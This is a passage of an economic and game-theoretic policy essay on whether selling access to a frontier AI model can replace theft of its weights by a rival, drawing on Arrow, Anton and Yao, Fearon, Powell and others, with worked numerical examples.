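Contact with the owner's staff and systems may also make theft easier. If access raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, an attempt yields 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, and a penalty of 12 no longer deters theft. The owner would have to detect at least half of all attempts, or put more than 40 at stake.

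The penalty of 12 also depends on the rival losing 40 when the owner withdraws access, even if the theft has succeeded. If the owner withdraws only the model that the rival copied, a successful thief loses nothing it needs. The withdrawal then hurts the rival only if the theft fails, and the expected penalty falls to 0.3 × 0.6 × 40 = 7.2. For access to deter theft, the owner must be able to withhold something that the stolen copy can't replace, such as the next model, technical support or chips.

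| Situation | What an attempt yields | Expected penalty | Does the rival steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| Access, but no detection | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Access, detection chance 0.3 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Same, but a successful thief loses nothing | 10 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Access raises the chance of success to 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Yes |

Distillation can also weaken the penalty. If the rival has saved enough of the model's answers to keep half of the 40 after losing access, the expected penalty is only 6. The owner can reduce this problem by limiting use, but tighter limits also make access less valuable to an honest customer.

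### The conditions for replacing theft

Let *q′* be the chance that a theft succeeds once the rival has access. Access replaces theft if

chance of detection × what the rival would lose ≥ q′ × (value of a copy − value of access) − cost of an attempt

The price must also be acceptable to both sides. More generous access helps meet the condition on theft because it narrows the gap between using the model and owning it, and gives the rival more to lose. In the example, with a price of 10 and a detection chance of 0.3, access must be worth at least 47 to the rival. A token offer of an old model with tight limits could cost the owner money and leave theft almost as attractive as before.

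Access assists theft if it increases q′, or reduces the cost of an attempt, by enough to outweigh the smaller prize and the penalty. Access can hurt the owner even when each attempt is worth less to the rival than before the agreement. In the example, an attempt with a 0.6 chance of success yields 20, down from 30, but the rival is more likely to end up with the weights. Suppose that the owner never detects a theft and that its losses total 60 if the rival has both access and a copy. At a price of 10, the owner would lose 34 on average, compared with 24 if it had refused the deal.

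Some price could still suit both. The owner would need at least 20, and the rival would pay up to 40 because access would help it steal. A known thief that meant to stop would pay no more than 20, so a higher offer from one should worry the owner. An ordinary customer who could not steal, however, would pay up to 50 for the same service.

By the same test, staged access is most fragile at the beginning. If the first stage is worth only 10 to the rival, a stolen copy adds 90 and an attempt yields 26. With a detection chance of 0.3, the rival must expect the remaining stages to be worth about 87 after payment before it will refrain from stealing. Its restraint therefore depends almost entirely on the promise of later access, when neither side has much reason to trust the other.

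If the owner only shares profits, the rival can still gain the full 100 by stealing the technology. The expected gain from an attempt is 30, so at the same chance of detection, deterring theft would require the rival to risk losing payments worth 100. This is more than four times what the owner could expect to lose from theft. Profit sharing may still reduce a rival's fear of falling behind, but an owner that wants to prevent theft probably has to combine it with access or much better detection.

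Joint development is the most likely to fail the test, because it tends to increase q′ and gives the rival know-how that the owner can't withdraw. It works best between partners that already have little reason to steal from each other. Hosted access suits a rival that mainly wants to use AI, for example in its factories or hospitals, but is much less useful to one that wants secrecy or independence.

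### How free models change the bargain

A rival can also download an open-weight model for free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such releases spread the capacity to develop and benefit from AI beyond a small group of companies. How much open-weight models reduce the value of access or theft depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the latest measurement. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

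Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, similar to the gap in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months from an October 2025 analysis. These figures and Raschka's come from different indexes, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

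The lag also differs by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for computer security, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. A government interested in cyber operations therefore has more to gain from a closed model than the general figures indicate. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the overall lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months as their developers lose access to chips and find distillation harder.

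A short lag limits how long a stolen model stays valuable. Suppose the 100 in the example is the value of a full year's lead over free models, gained evenly over time until a free model catches up. With a lag of 93 days, a stolen copy is worth only about 25, and an attempt barely covers its cost. With a lag of six and a half months, the copy is worth about 54 and an attempt yields about 12. However, Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a thief who took an unreleased model could have a longer lead.

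Free models can also eliminate the market for hosted access before they end theft. In the next table, the rival can get part of the 100 from a free model, and the other figures, including the owner's losses, are unchanged. The owner still needs a price of at least −4.

| Value of the free model to the rival | Highest price it would pay for access | What theft yields without a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
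| 0 | 20 | 30 | Access deal possible |
| 20 | 8 | 22 | Access deal possible |
| 40 | −4 | 14 | Deal only if the owner pays 4 |
| 50 | −10 | 10 | No access deal, and theft still pays |
| 75 | 0 | 0 | Theft no longer pays |

If a free model is worth 50 to the rival, hosted access is useless to it, but a stolen copy would still add 50. When the free model is worth between 40 and 75, an access deal no longer works, but the rival still has reason to steal. In practice, free models would also take some of the owner's customers, which would reduce its losses from theft and give it less reason to pay the rival not to steal. The range is narrower if hosted access is worth almost as much as a copy, as it may be for a company that only wants the model's answers.

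Free models also make exclusion a weaker punishment. If a free model is worth 20 to the rival, the rival loses at most 30 when it is excluded, even if the owner charges nothing for access. With a detection chance of 0.3, the expected penalty is at most 9, which is less than the 10 the rival gains by stealing in addition to having access. An access agreement can therefore stop preventing theft once a third party publishes its model's weights.

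Owners already face this competition in ordinary sales. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Owners can respond by selling things that free models lack, such as earlier access to new models, technical support and the computing power to run them. A thief would also find these harder to replace, so they are the benefits whose loss is most likely to deter theft.

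## How hidden information blocks a deal

If the owner of an AI model and its rival both knew what the model is worth and how likely a theft is to succeed, they could easily find a price for access that suits both. But the owner knows more about its model and defences, and the rival knows more about its hackers. Each can gain by hiding or distorting what it knows, so a deal that would benefit both may fail.

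### Judging knowledge before buying it

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Sellers avoid this problem if they keep legal rights over the information's use, because buyers can then look first and still have to pay to use it. But Arrow doubted that any law could fully protect something so intangible. Using information tends to reveal part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

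A buyer that can't inspect information before paying may offer what such information is worth on average. Suppose a laboratory offers to sell a rival a secret training method that is worth either 100 or nothing to the rival, and the rival considers both equally likely. The rival would pay at most 50. If sharing a good method would cost the laboratory 60 in lost business, it would accept that price only if the method were worthless. A rival that realizes this offers nothing, even though both sides would gain from trading a good method at any price between 60 and 100.

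A finished AI model is easier to sell because the rival can try it on the owner's computers. The rival can set its own tasks and compare the answers with those of free models, and if it decides not to buy, it never receives the weights. The owner still risks distillation and the rival still risks losing some privacy, but a cap on the number of questions limits both risks. If the owner later hands over the weights, the rival can repeat its questions and hold back part of the payment until the answers match the earlier ones.

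Trials are much less useful for selling training know-how, because the valuable part may fit in a few sentences. Instead, an outside evaluator could study the method in confidence and report only how much it would improve the rival's models. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) points out that an intermediary such as a venture capitalist can value an idea and has less reason than a buyer to take it. The paper also describes a model by Biais and Perotti in which a project needs the approval of two experts. An expert who wanted to steal the idea would need the other's opinion, but asking for it could reveal to the second expert that the idea was good and worth stealing from the first.

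Two hostile governments may not find an evaluator they both trust, although two companies probably could. Each evaluator who learns the method could also leak it.

### Getting paid without property rights

An inventor can sometimes earn money from an unpatented idea that anyone could copy. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, studied an inventor with little wealth who could sell to either of two competing firms. If the inventor asks for a contract before revealing anything, the firms offer little, because people with worthless ideas would sign the same contract. The inventor does better to reveal the invention to one firm for free and then ask for payment. The firm pays because the inventor could still tell its competitor.

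Suppose an invention is worth 100 to a firm if only that firm has it, and 30 to each of two firms if both have it. The competitor would pay up to about 30, so the first firm has to offer the inventor about that much to keep quiet, and it keeps about 70. The contract ties the payment to the firm's profits. An inventor who received a poor offer would gain by going to the competitor, so the threat to do so doesn't depend on spite. The threat is worthless if competition would wipe out both firms' profits, because the competitor would then pay nothing.

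Unlike this inventor, a frontier AI laboratory uses its own invention. If a second company would pay 30 for a method but would then take 40 of business from the laboratory, the laboratory won't carry out its threat to sell to that company, and the first company can probably see this. The threat is also weak if several companies already have methods nearly as good, because the first company then has little exclusivity to protect. A government is even less likely to give a third country a tool for attacking computer networks to punish a buyer that didn't pay. The model also assumes that both sides can observe profits and that a court enforces contracts, and neither is true of a deal with an intelligence agency.

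The threat is more credible when it comes from a researcher who leaves a laboratory, has no model to sell and could work for either of two companies. Trade-secret law restrains such researchers at home but may do little once they move abroad.

A thief who has copied a model's weights could also make the threat, by demanding that the owner pay it not to pass them on. The owner would then be in the position of the first firm. But the thief can't prove that it hasn't kept another copy to sell later, and no court would enforce a contract between them. The owner may therefore refuse to pay even if the demand is smaller than the loss it fears.

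Sellers can also reveal only part of what they know. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), the seller gives away some knowledge and stakes its own money on the value of the rest. Suppose each of two buyers has a 20% chance of developing a product on its own, and the seller's full knowledge would raise that chance to 60%. The product is worth 100 to a buyer if the other buyer fails to develop it. The table shows what the paper's formula gives for this example.

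| Seller's stake | Buyers' chance of success after the free disclosure | Seller's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 |

A seller can vouch for its knowledge by staking money that goes to the buyer if the buyer fails. A seller with poor knowledge is more likely to lose this money, so a large stake shows that the seller expects the buyer to succeed. A seller with nothing to stake has to prove its knowledge is good by giving all of it away. A large AI company can stake a lot, so it might not need to reveal much. But both sides must be able to verify whether the buyer succeeded, and a rival government could falsely claim that it failed in order to collect the money.

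Anton and Yao found that when the law protects only part of a seller's knowledge, the seller earns more by selling the protected part first, because the proceeds give it more to stake on the rest. This suggests that an AI owner would earn more by selling hosted access before know-how.

The most valuable methods may never reach the market. In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) found that innovators protect large inventions mainly through secrecy when property rights offer limited protection. An owner would then be least willing to describe the methods a rival most wants to license.

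### Evidence from start-ups and patents

Start-ups face a mild version of this problem when they offer technology to a large company that could imitate it. *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000) examines whether start-ups cooperated with established firms, for example through licensing, or competed with them. The sample was 118 technology start-ups, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. Start-ups were more likely to cooperate if they controlled their intellectual property, had links to venture capitalists, or needed specialised assets, such as factories or distribution, that were costly to acquire.

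Stern and Gans (2009), in *Competing for the Market and the Market for Ideas*, give the rates of cooperation for four groups.

| Can the start-up's invention keep the established firm from developing its own? | Established firm's assets don't add value | Established firm's assets add value |
|---|---|---|
| No | 14% | 30% |
| Yes | 34% | 56% |

Start-ups that could block imitation cooperated 20 to 26 percentage points more often than those that couldn't. These are simple comparisons, and some of the difference may reflect industry, since biotechnology firms have stronger patents than most and also differ in other ways. About one in seven start-ups in the worst position cooperated, so weak property rights make deals rarer but don't rule them out.

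The timing of patents provides better evidence of cause and effect. A patent office can take years to decide on an application, and the invention doesn't change when it decides. Gans, Hsu and Stern (2008), in *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market For Ideas*, found that firms sometimes license technology before the office allows the patent, but reach agreements at a significantly higher rate afterwards. Allowance seemed to matter most for long-lived technologies and those without other supports such as copyright, reputation or brokers.

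AI models have short lives, so a patent that takes years to arrive would do little to protect a model that its owner replaces within a year. A patent also requires the owner to publish the method, and a foreign government can ignore the patent. The start-up results are more encouraging for cases where the rival has complementary assets that the owner needs. Such a rival resembles the established firms in the right-hand column, where cooperation was more common even without control over imitation.

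### Bluffing about theft and security

The two sides can also disagree about what happens if they don't make a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when a settlement would spare them the losses of war. One of his two main answers is that each government has private information about its strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it. The other, commitment problems, can prevent a deal even when neither side has private information.

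In his example, two states bargain over $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from a fight, and both would prefer many possible divisions to fighting. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, agreement becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%.

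The same thing can happen to the price of hosted access. In the earlier illustration, access is worth 50 to the rival and costs the owner 20, a stolen copy is worth 100 to the rival and costs the owner 60, and an attempt costs the rival 10. As before, suppose access would end the theft.

| Rival's estimate of the chance of theft | Owner's estimate | Most the rival would pay | Least the owner would accept |
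|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | −10 |
| 15% | 15% | 45 | 11 |
| 50% | 15% | 10 | 11 |
| 15% | 50% | 45 | −10 |

If both sides share the same estimate, either one leaves room for a deal. The range disappears in the third row, where the rival is confident in its hackers and the owner is confident in its security. The range widens when both sides are pessimistic, as in the last row.

The two sides could solve the problem by sharing what they know if both told the truth, but each has a reason to exaggerate. A rival with only a 20% chance of stealing the model would pay up to 40 for it, but if it persuaded the owner that its chance was 50%, the owner would think it willing to pay only 10. The owner wants its security to look better than it is, because a rival that expects theft to fail will pay more. Each side therefore has reason to doubt the other's claims.

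Fearon shows that when the speaker loses nothing by making a statement, the side making the demand may do best to ignore it. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German leaders. Actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can also bring about the war that the two sides want to avoid.

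A rival could prove its skill by breaking in and returning a harmless file. But the break-in might also show the owner which security hole to close, so the rival could lose the ability it had demonstrated. This is Arrow's problem again, since knowledge of a security hole loses value when its holder reveals it. An owner that explained how its defences work could likewise help attackers. The owner would do better to let independent testers attack its systems and publish only how often they succeeded, although a suspicious rival might not believe the testers.

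Some rivals would rather look weaker than they are. Fearon notes that states hide capabilities when revealing them would make their own attack less likely to succeed. A rival that intends to steal has the same reason to hide what it can do, so an owner can't treat silence as evidence of weakness.

Uncertainty can lead even a sensible owner to choose a price that results in attempted theft. Suppose the owner knows that the rival's chance of succeeding at theft is either 50% or 20%, but not which. At a price of 10, both kinds of rival accept, and the owner loses 10 after the cost of access. At a price of 40, the weaker rival accepts and the owner gains 20, but the stronger one refuses and tries to steal, for an expected loss of 30. The higher price is better on average unless the chance of facing the stronger rival is above 60%. If the owner charges 40 and the rival is the stronger kind, they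 miss a deal at a price between −10 and 10 that both would have preferred.

Baliga and Sjöström explain that a mediator can prevent war between two states that know each other's strength but not how much each minds the cost of war. The mediator can propose shares in proportion to their strength, and both will accept. If the states don't know each other's strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even with a binding treaty. A strong state insists on a large share, and a weak one would claim to be strong unless asking for a large share also risked war. For AI, this suggests that uncertainty about how much a rival fears sanctions is easier to overcome than uncertainty about how good its hackers are.

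### Theft that nobody notices

Hidden information still causes trouble after the two sides sign. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied states that can invest in arms to shift the balance of power. If the enemy can see the investment, its threat to attack first deters the state from arming. If the enemy can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and finish before the enemy can stop it. The enemy may then attack on suspicion, sometimes when the state isn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

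Investment in hacking is at least as easy to hide as a weapons programme. Where a state might respond to such a programme with a preventive attack, the technology's owner can cut off the rival's access. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the rival would lose 40 from exclusion, gains 10 from an attempted theft and triggers an alarm in 30% of attempts. The expected penalty is 12, which exceeds the gain and deters the rival. But if the alarms also go off 10% of the time when the rival has done nothing, an honest rival already faces a 10% risk of exclusion. Stealing raises that risk by only 20 percentage points, so the expected extra penalty is 8. This is less than the gain of 10, so the rival does better by stealing.

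False alarms also make punishment hard to justify. If the rival tries to steal in one month out of ten, three alarms in four are false. If it never steals, every alarm is false, and an owner that acts on one loses a good customer. An owner that trusted the rival completely would therefore stop acting on alarms, and the rival could steal without being punished. So some theft is likely to continue even under an agreement that works fairly well.

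A year with no detected attempts may also be weak evidence that a rival isn't trying to steal the technology. If the owner detects 30% of attempts, a rival that tries every month has a 1.4% chance of going unnoticed all year. If the owner detects 5%, the chance is 54%. Owners rarely know their own detection rate because they can't count the thefts they missed. Even when they detect a theft, they may not be able to tell whether the rival or someone else was responsible.

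### What spies and inspectors could see

Espionage could make a bargain easier by showing each side how strong the other is. A rival with a source inside a lab knows what the model can do and how well the owner guards it, so it is less likely to overestimate its chances of theft. Failed break-ins also lower a rival's estimate of those chances. Suppose a rival thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 15%. After three failures, its average estimate falls from about 33% to about 21%, and the most it would pay for access in the example rises from about 28 to about 39.

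However, spying may widen the disagreement if only one side does it well. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon attributes much of this gap to Japan's far better intelligence service. Russia refused to make real concessions because it didn't know what Japan knew. An AI owner that hasn't noticed a spy could likewise hold out for a price that its rival knows it needn't pay.

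Inspection could give both sides the same information. The proposals already described would reveal a good deal about what happens in data centres but much less about theft.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and auditing data centres, as in Plan A | How much declared computing power each side has | Undeclared sites, and copies of weights in storage |
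| Renewable chip certificates, as in the Secure Chips Agreement | Which holders still meet the terms when they renew | What a chip computed between renewals, and chips from other suppliers |
| Cloud providers classifying workloads | Large training runs by their customers | Where the customer got its weights or methods |

These checks are better for enforcing limits on training than a ban on theft, because training a frontier model takes many chips running for a long time. Copying a file takes almost no computing power, and running a stolen model for a few users takes far less than training one. Inspectors might notice that a country's models are better than its declared chips should allow, but better research or open-weight models could also explain the difference.

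Inspectors would probably have to compare the rival's weights with the owner's to establish theft. Both sides would have to expose their most valuable files, and each would suspect the inspectors of spying. A sealed computer that revealed only whether the weights matched would reduce the risk of spying if both sides trusted it. The rival could still submit a different model for the test. The comparison would also miss distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers has different weights.

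## Why promises about later conduct fail

Inspection can only resolve disagreements about facts, but a side sometimes refuses a deal because it understands the other side well enough. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and war became more likely as it grew surer. A few days before the fighting began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he didn't "see any way of accommodating" Hitler.

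### Concessions that change the next bargain

In Powell's explanation, two sides repeatedly divide something valuable, and nobody can enforce a promise about later divisions. Either side can fight now to secure its share for good, though fighting causes losses. If one side is about to become stronger, it has to compensate the other today for its future losses to avoid a fight. But it can't hand over more than it has today, and nobody will believe that it will later accept less than it could get by fighting.

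Suppose an owner and a rival divide a prize worth 100 in each of two rounds, and neither discounts the future. Conflict now would settle both rounds and cost the owner 10. The owner would win with probability 0.8, so conflict is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to it. The rival asks for a technology that would cut the owner's probability of winning to 0.3 in the second round. After the transfer, conflict over the remaining 100 would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the owner, and the rival would have no reason to offer more than that. Even if the rival gave up the entire first prize, peace would be worth at most 120 to the owner, which is less than the 150 it expects from conflict now, so the deal fails.

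| Owner's winning chance in round two | Value of conflict now | Most the owner can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 120 | No deal |
| 0.6 | 150 | 150 | Owner is indifferent |
| 0.7 | 150 | 160 | Deal possible |

Both sides lose when the deal fails. If conflict also reduces the rival's payoff by 10, the rival expects only 30 from it. Both would prefer to conflict a division that gave the owner 155 and the rival 45 over the two rounds. But the rival would then have to leave the owner 55 in the second round, when an offer of 20 would be enough.

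Powell states the condition for failure generally. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the two sides could secure by fighting, B the value of everything they have to divide, now and later, and side 1 the one that is becoming stronger. Bargaining fails if

δM₁(next round) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting now. In the 0.3 case, the rival's fighting value rises from 30 to 60, while the parties save only 20 by keeping the peace. The deal would therefore fail even if the owner were the better bargainer in the second round.

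Powell argues that indivisible prizes cause conflict for the same reason. Two sides that can't split a prize could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a fight but without the losses from fighting. Both would prefer the draw to a fight, but whoever lost it would then have reason to fight anyway.

In Powell's main example, power shifts regardless of what the two sides agree, for instance because one economy grows faster, and only war can stop the shift. An owner considering a transfer can simply refuse, which is less damaging than war. In disputes over AI, "conflict" therefore usually means refusing the transfer and resisting the theft attempts that follow. If the rival is catching up on its own, the owner can also deny it chips or other inputs, or sabotage its systems.

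*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would go to the extreme of starting a preventive war over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Strikes on data centres would be more certain to do damage, but they could provoke nuclear retaliation, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

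### A rival that may get the technology anyway

Refusing a transfer is less useful if the rival will soon have the technology anyway. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a state with a new weapon and a second state that may acquire it in any period, through the weapon's general spread, spying or its own development work. The first state can attack to prevent this, or it can accept concessions until the second state acquires the weapon.

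The first state attacks only if the expected shift in power exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war and the second state is likely enough to get the weapon soon. Suppose the first state would win 90% of the time now and 50% once both have the weapon, war would cost each side 10% of the contested benefits in every period, and the discount factor is 0.9. By the paper's condition, the first state attacks if the second state's chance of acquiring the weapon is above about 11% per period. If war costs each side 15%, the threshold rises to about 28%, and if it costs each side 20%, the first state never attacks.

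A sale guarantees that the rival gets the technology, so an owner could tolerate a 10% yearly risk of theft and still refuse to sell. In the model, owners can also wait too long. If the rival's chances improve each year, the owner has reason to postpone a response that would also hurt itself until the danger is close, and the rival may succeed first. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why the United States didn't use force to protect its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build them than it did.

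A rival that is nearly finished therefore has reason to keep inspectors out, since what they find could prompt the owner to act against it. A rival making slow progress may gain by letting them in, because inspection can reassure the owner.

### The rival's promise not to use it against the owner

An owner that hands over a general-purpose model will want the rival to promise, for example, not to use it to attack the owner's networks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar promise by the side in the lead. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

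A rival country might break its promise to an owner because a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. The people who made the promise may also lose office or change their minds, especially once they have more power than they expected.

Patell and Guest find that spending money to demonstrate good intentions wouldn't help, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from being trusted than a peaceful one and would pay just as readily. A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but voters may not punish it for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant state may no longer care what others think. Patell and Guest consider it more promising for a state to put up assets that it would lose if it broke its promise and get back if it kept it, but this approach is largely untried.

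In the 0.3 case of the two-round example, the owner needs 50 in the second round, and the rival gains 30 by offering 20 instead. To remove that temptation, the deposit would have to be worth more than 30 to the rival. It would also have to be held where the rival couldn't seize it, and still be worth that much after the technology had changed the rival's circumstances.

The owner could also try to build a model that can't help with an attack, but developers still can't make a model refuse reliably, and even a harmless-looking model might help design a weapon or a successor without the same limits. Checking such a guarantee would require evidence about every known system and proof that no secret ones exist. Hosted access reduces these problems.

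But a promise doesn't always have to be fully convincing. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or may expect to catch up. In either case, a little reassurance that lasts only a few years could be enough to prevent an attack.

### The rival's promise not to pass it on

A rival that has lawfully received a model's weights can sell copies to others. Suppose a third party would pay 30 for a copy, and competition from this buyer would cost the rival 10 and the owner 25. The rival would gain 20 by selling, but the rival and the owner together would lose 5. The owner could pay the rival between 20 and 25 not to sell, but the rival could make the same threat a year later or sell a copy secretly.

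A buyer can resell the copy too, so the first seller probably gets the best price. This gives the rival a reason to sell early. The rival would not be tempted to sell if competition from the third party would cost it more than 30. A company that makes its money from the model may therefore be less likely to sell a copy than a government that wants to strengthen its allies.

Resale can also upset relations between countries that had no part in the original deal. Bas and Coe conclude that competition between major powers can unintentionally cause wars elsewhere, as new weapons spread to other states.

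Even if the rival keeps its promise, other thieves remain. Suppose ten rivals each have an independent 10% chance of stealing a model in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. A deal that stops one of them from trying lowers that chance only to about 61%, so the owner still needs nearly all of its security.

If the owner has to keep paying for security after a deal, the gain from the deal can disappear. In an earlier example, a sale that destroyed value still produced a total gain of 2.5, because the buyer saved 5 on theft and the owner saved 5 on security. Without the owner's saving, the sale would produce a total loss of 2.5, and no price would benefit both sides.

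Other thieves also make refusal less valuable, because the owner may lose its lead whether or not it sells. The owner might then accept less for the technology, unless the prospective buyer is the rival it fears most.

### The owner's promise to keep supplying

A rival that relies on hosted access has to trust the owner not to end it or raise the price. In the earlier illustration, the rival would pay at most 20 for access worth 50, because it could steal instead. If it signs and disbands its hackers, it can no longer fall back on theft the next year, and the owner can charge nearly 50. A rival that expects this will keep its hackers even if it doesn't intend to use them, and the owner will have to keep paying for security.

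*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments to treat access to frontier models as a strategic dependency and to negotiate enforceable guarantees of continued access and fallback rights to purchase. It advises organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model in reserve. The paper cites the exemptions for trusted partners that the United States improvised in June 2026 as evidence that access depends on diplomacy.

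However, protecting the rival from a cut-off also weakens the penalty for theft. In the same illustration, a 30% chance of losing access worth 40 was only slightly more than enough to deter theft. If a second supplier could replace more than about 7 of that 40, the penalty would no longer deter it.

An unconditional promise of supply would remove the penalty for theft, so the owner has to keep the right to cut off a thief. The rival then has to trust the owner not to use a false alarm as an excuse to demand more money. The two sides could let an independent arbiter judge the evidence, if they can agree on one and are willing to show it what they know.

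### A government's promise for its companies and successors

Governments often make promises that other people will have to keep. A company may raise its prices after its government promised affordable access, or a new administration may block exports that the last one allowed. According to Powell, one reason bargainers can't commit to future divisions of what they are bargaining over is that one Congress can't bind another.

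Foreign governments may not distinguish between a state and its companies. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers saw the capabilities of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival might therefore treat a company's broken contract as a broken promise by its government, even if the government had no part in it.

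Domestic politics can also prevent a deal that would benefit the whole country. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power after winning a conflict than after settling. Suppose its country would win 80% of the time, fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, and whichever faction rules afterwards gets 80% of the country's share, with the rest going to the other faction. If the current rulers have a 90% chance of keeping power after a victory and a 50% chance after a settlement, they can expect about 53% of the prize from fighting. They can expect only 50% from a settlement, even one that gives their country the whole prize.

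The opposition would also be better off under a settlement, so it would promise the rulers a larger share in return for peace. But if it came to power, it would have no reason to keep that promise. A government that expects a confrontation over stolen technology to help it win an election could reject a good agreement for similar reasons.

### Small steps and side payments

An owner might avoid a sudden loss of power by transferring its technology in small steps. In the two-round example, it can accept any step that leaves its chance of winning at 60% or higher. The more rounds remain, the smaller the steps have to be. With eleven rounds to go, the owner could accept a fall of only two percentage points at a time, from 80% to 78%, because the loss would affect ten more rounds.

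Powell, and Baliga and Sjöström (2013) in *Bargaining and War*, discuss Fearon's result that gradual concessions can always prevent war if power changes smoothly with each one. The side making the concessions can still lose everything without a war. In Baliga and Sjöström's simplest version, if war would cost that side one period's total output and the discount factor is 0.9, the other side takes a further 1% of the contested resource each period until it has all of it.

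War becomes possible again if a small concession causes a large jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. How large the jump has to be depends on how much a war would destroy and which side has the stronger bargaining position. In one version of Powell's model, the conceding side has the stronger position and a war would destroy a tenth of the benefits. War is then certain only if the jump is more than about 11 percentage points.

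It is easier to expand access in small steps when a model is hosted than when its weights are handed over. But a small increase in access may bring a large increase in power. A slightly better model might be the first that can break into a well-defended network, and neither side may know this until someone tries.

*Side payments* can compensate the owner for a larger jump. In the 0.3 case, the owner gets 30 less from peace than from conflict. If the rival can pay slightly more than 30 from other funds in the first round, both sides do better than in a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström show more generally that if both sides know all the relevant facts and can pay any amount, they will never fight, even though neither can make binding promises.

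A rival that has to pay from its current output may not be able to pay enough, and it may be unable to borrow the rest because lenders also doubt its promises. This is probably a minor obstacle for a large AI company or a major government, but some governments may refuse to give up security for any amount of money. Bas and Coe argue that compensation for a very important weapon could be large enough to threaten the existence of the state that paid it.

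An aggressor that demands regular payments may also have to fight occasionally if it can't tell whether a missed payment reflects bad faith or a real inability to pay. In the model in *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010), it has to fight because otherwise the other side would never pay.

Yared's example is the tribute the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The Americans missed payments, partly because their budget was small and Congress objected. The demands grew, and war followed in 1801. An owner that paid a rival every year not to steal its models would be in a similar position, and a budget dispute could restart the thefts.

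### Mutual dependence and outside enforcement

If each side needs something from the other, each can punish a broken promise. In the 0.3 case, anything the owner could withhold in the second round would serve the same purpose as a deposit, as long as it was worth more than 30 to the rival. Chips or later models might qualify.

A transfer can also make the recipient less willing to fight. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Beviá and Corchón showing that the recipient then has more to lose and less left to take. But the transfer improves the recipient's chance of winning, and either effect can be larger. AI technology may also reduce the recipient's dependence on suppliers, since a rival that uses a model to design its own chips has less to fear from a supplier's refusal to sell.

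Two companies under the same courts can rely on those courts to enforce their promises. Powell compares this to arbitration, which both sides may prefer to an expensive lawsuit, but only if the loser can't ignore the ruling.

Governments have no comparable court. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that participating states could withhold advanced chips from "compute havens", places where developers can avoid the rules. That might work against a small country that buys all its chips abroad. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, and it would do little about violations that nobody detects.

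### An experiment on preventive war

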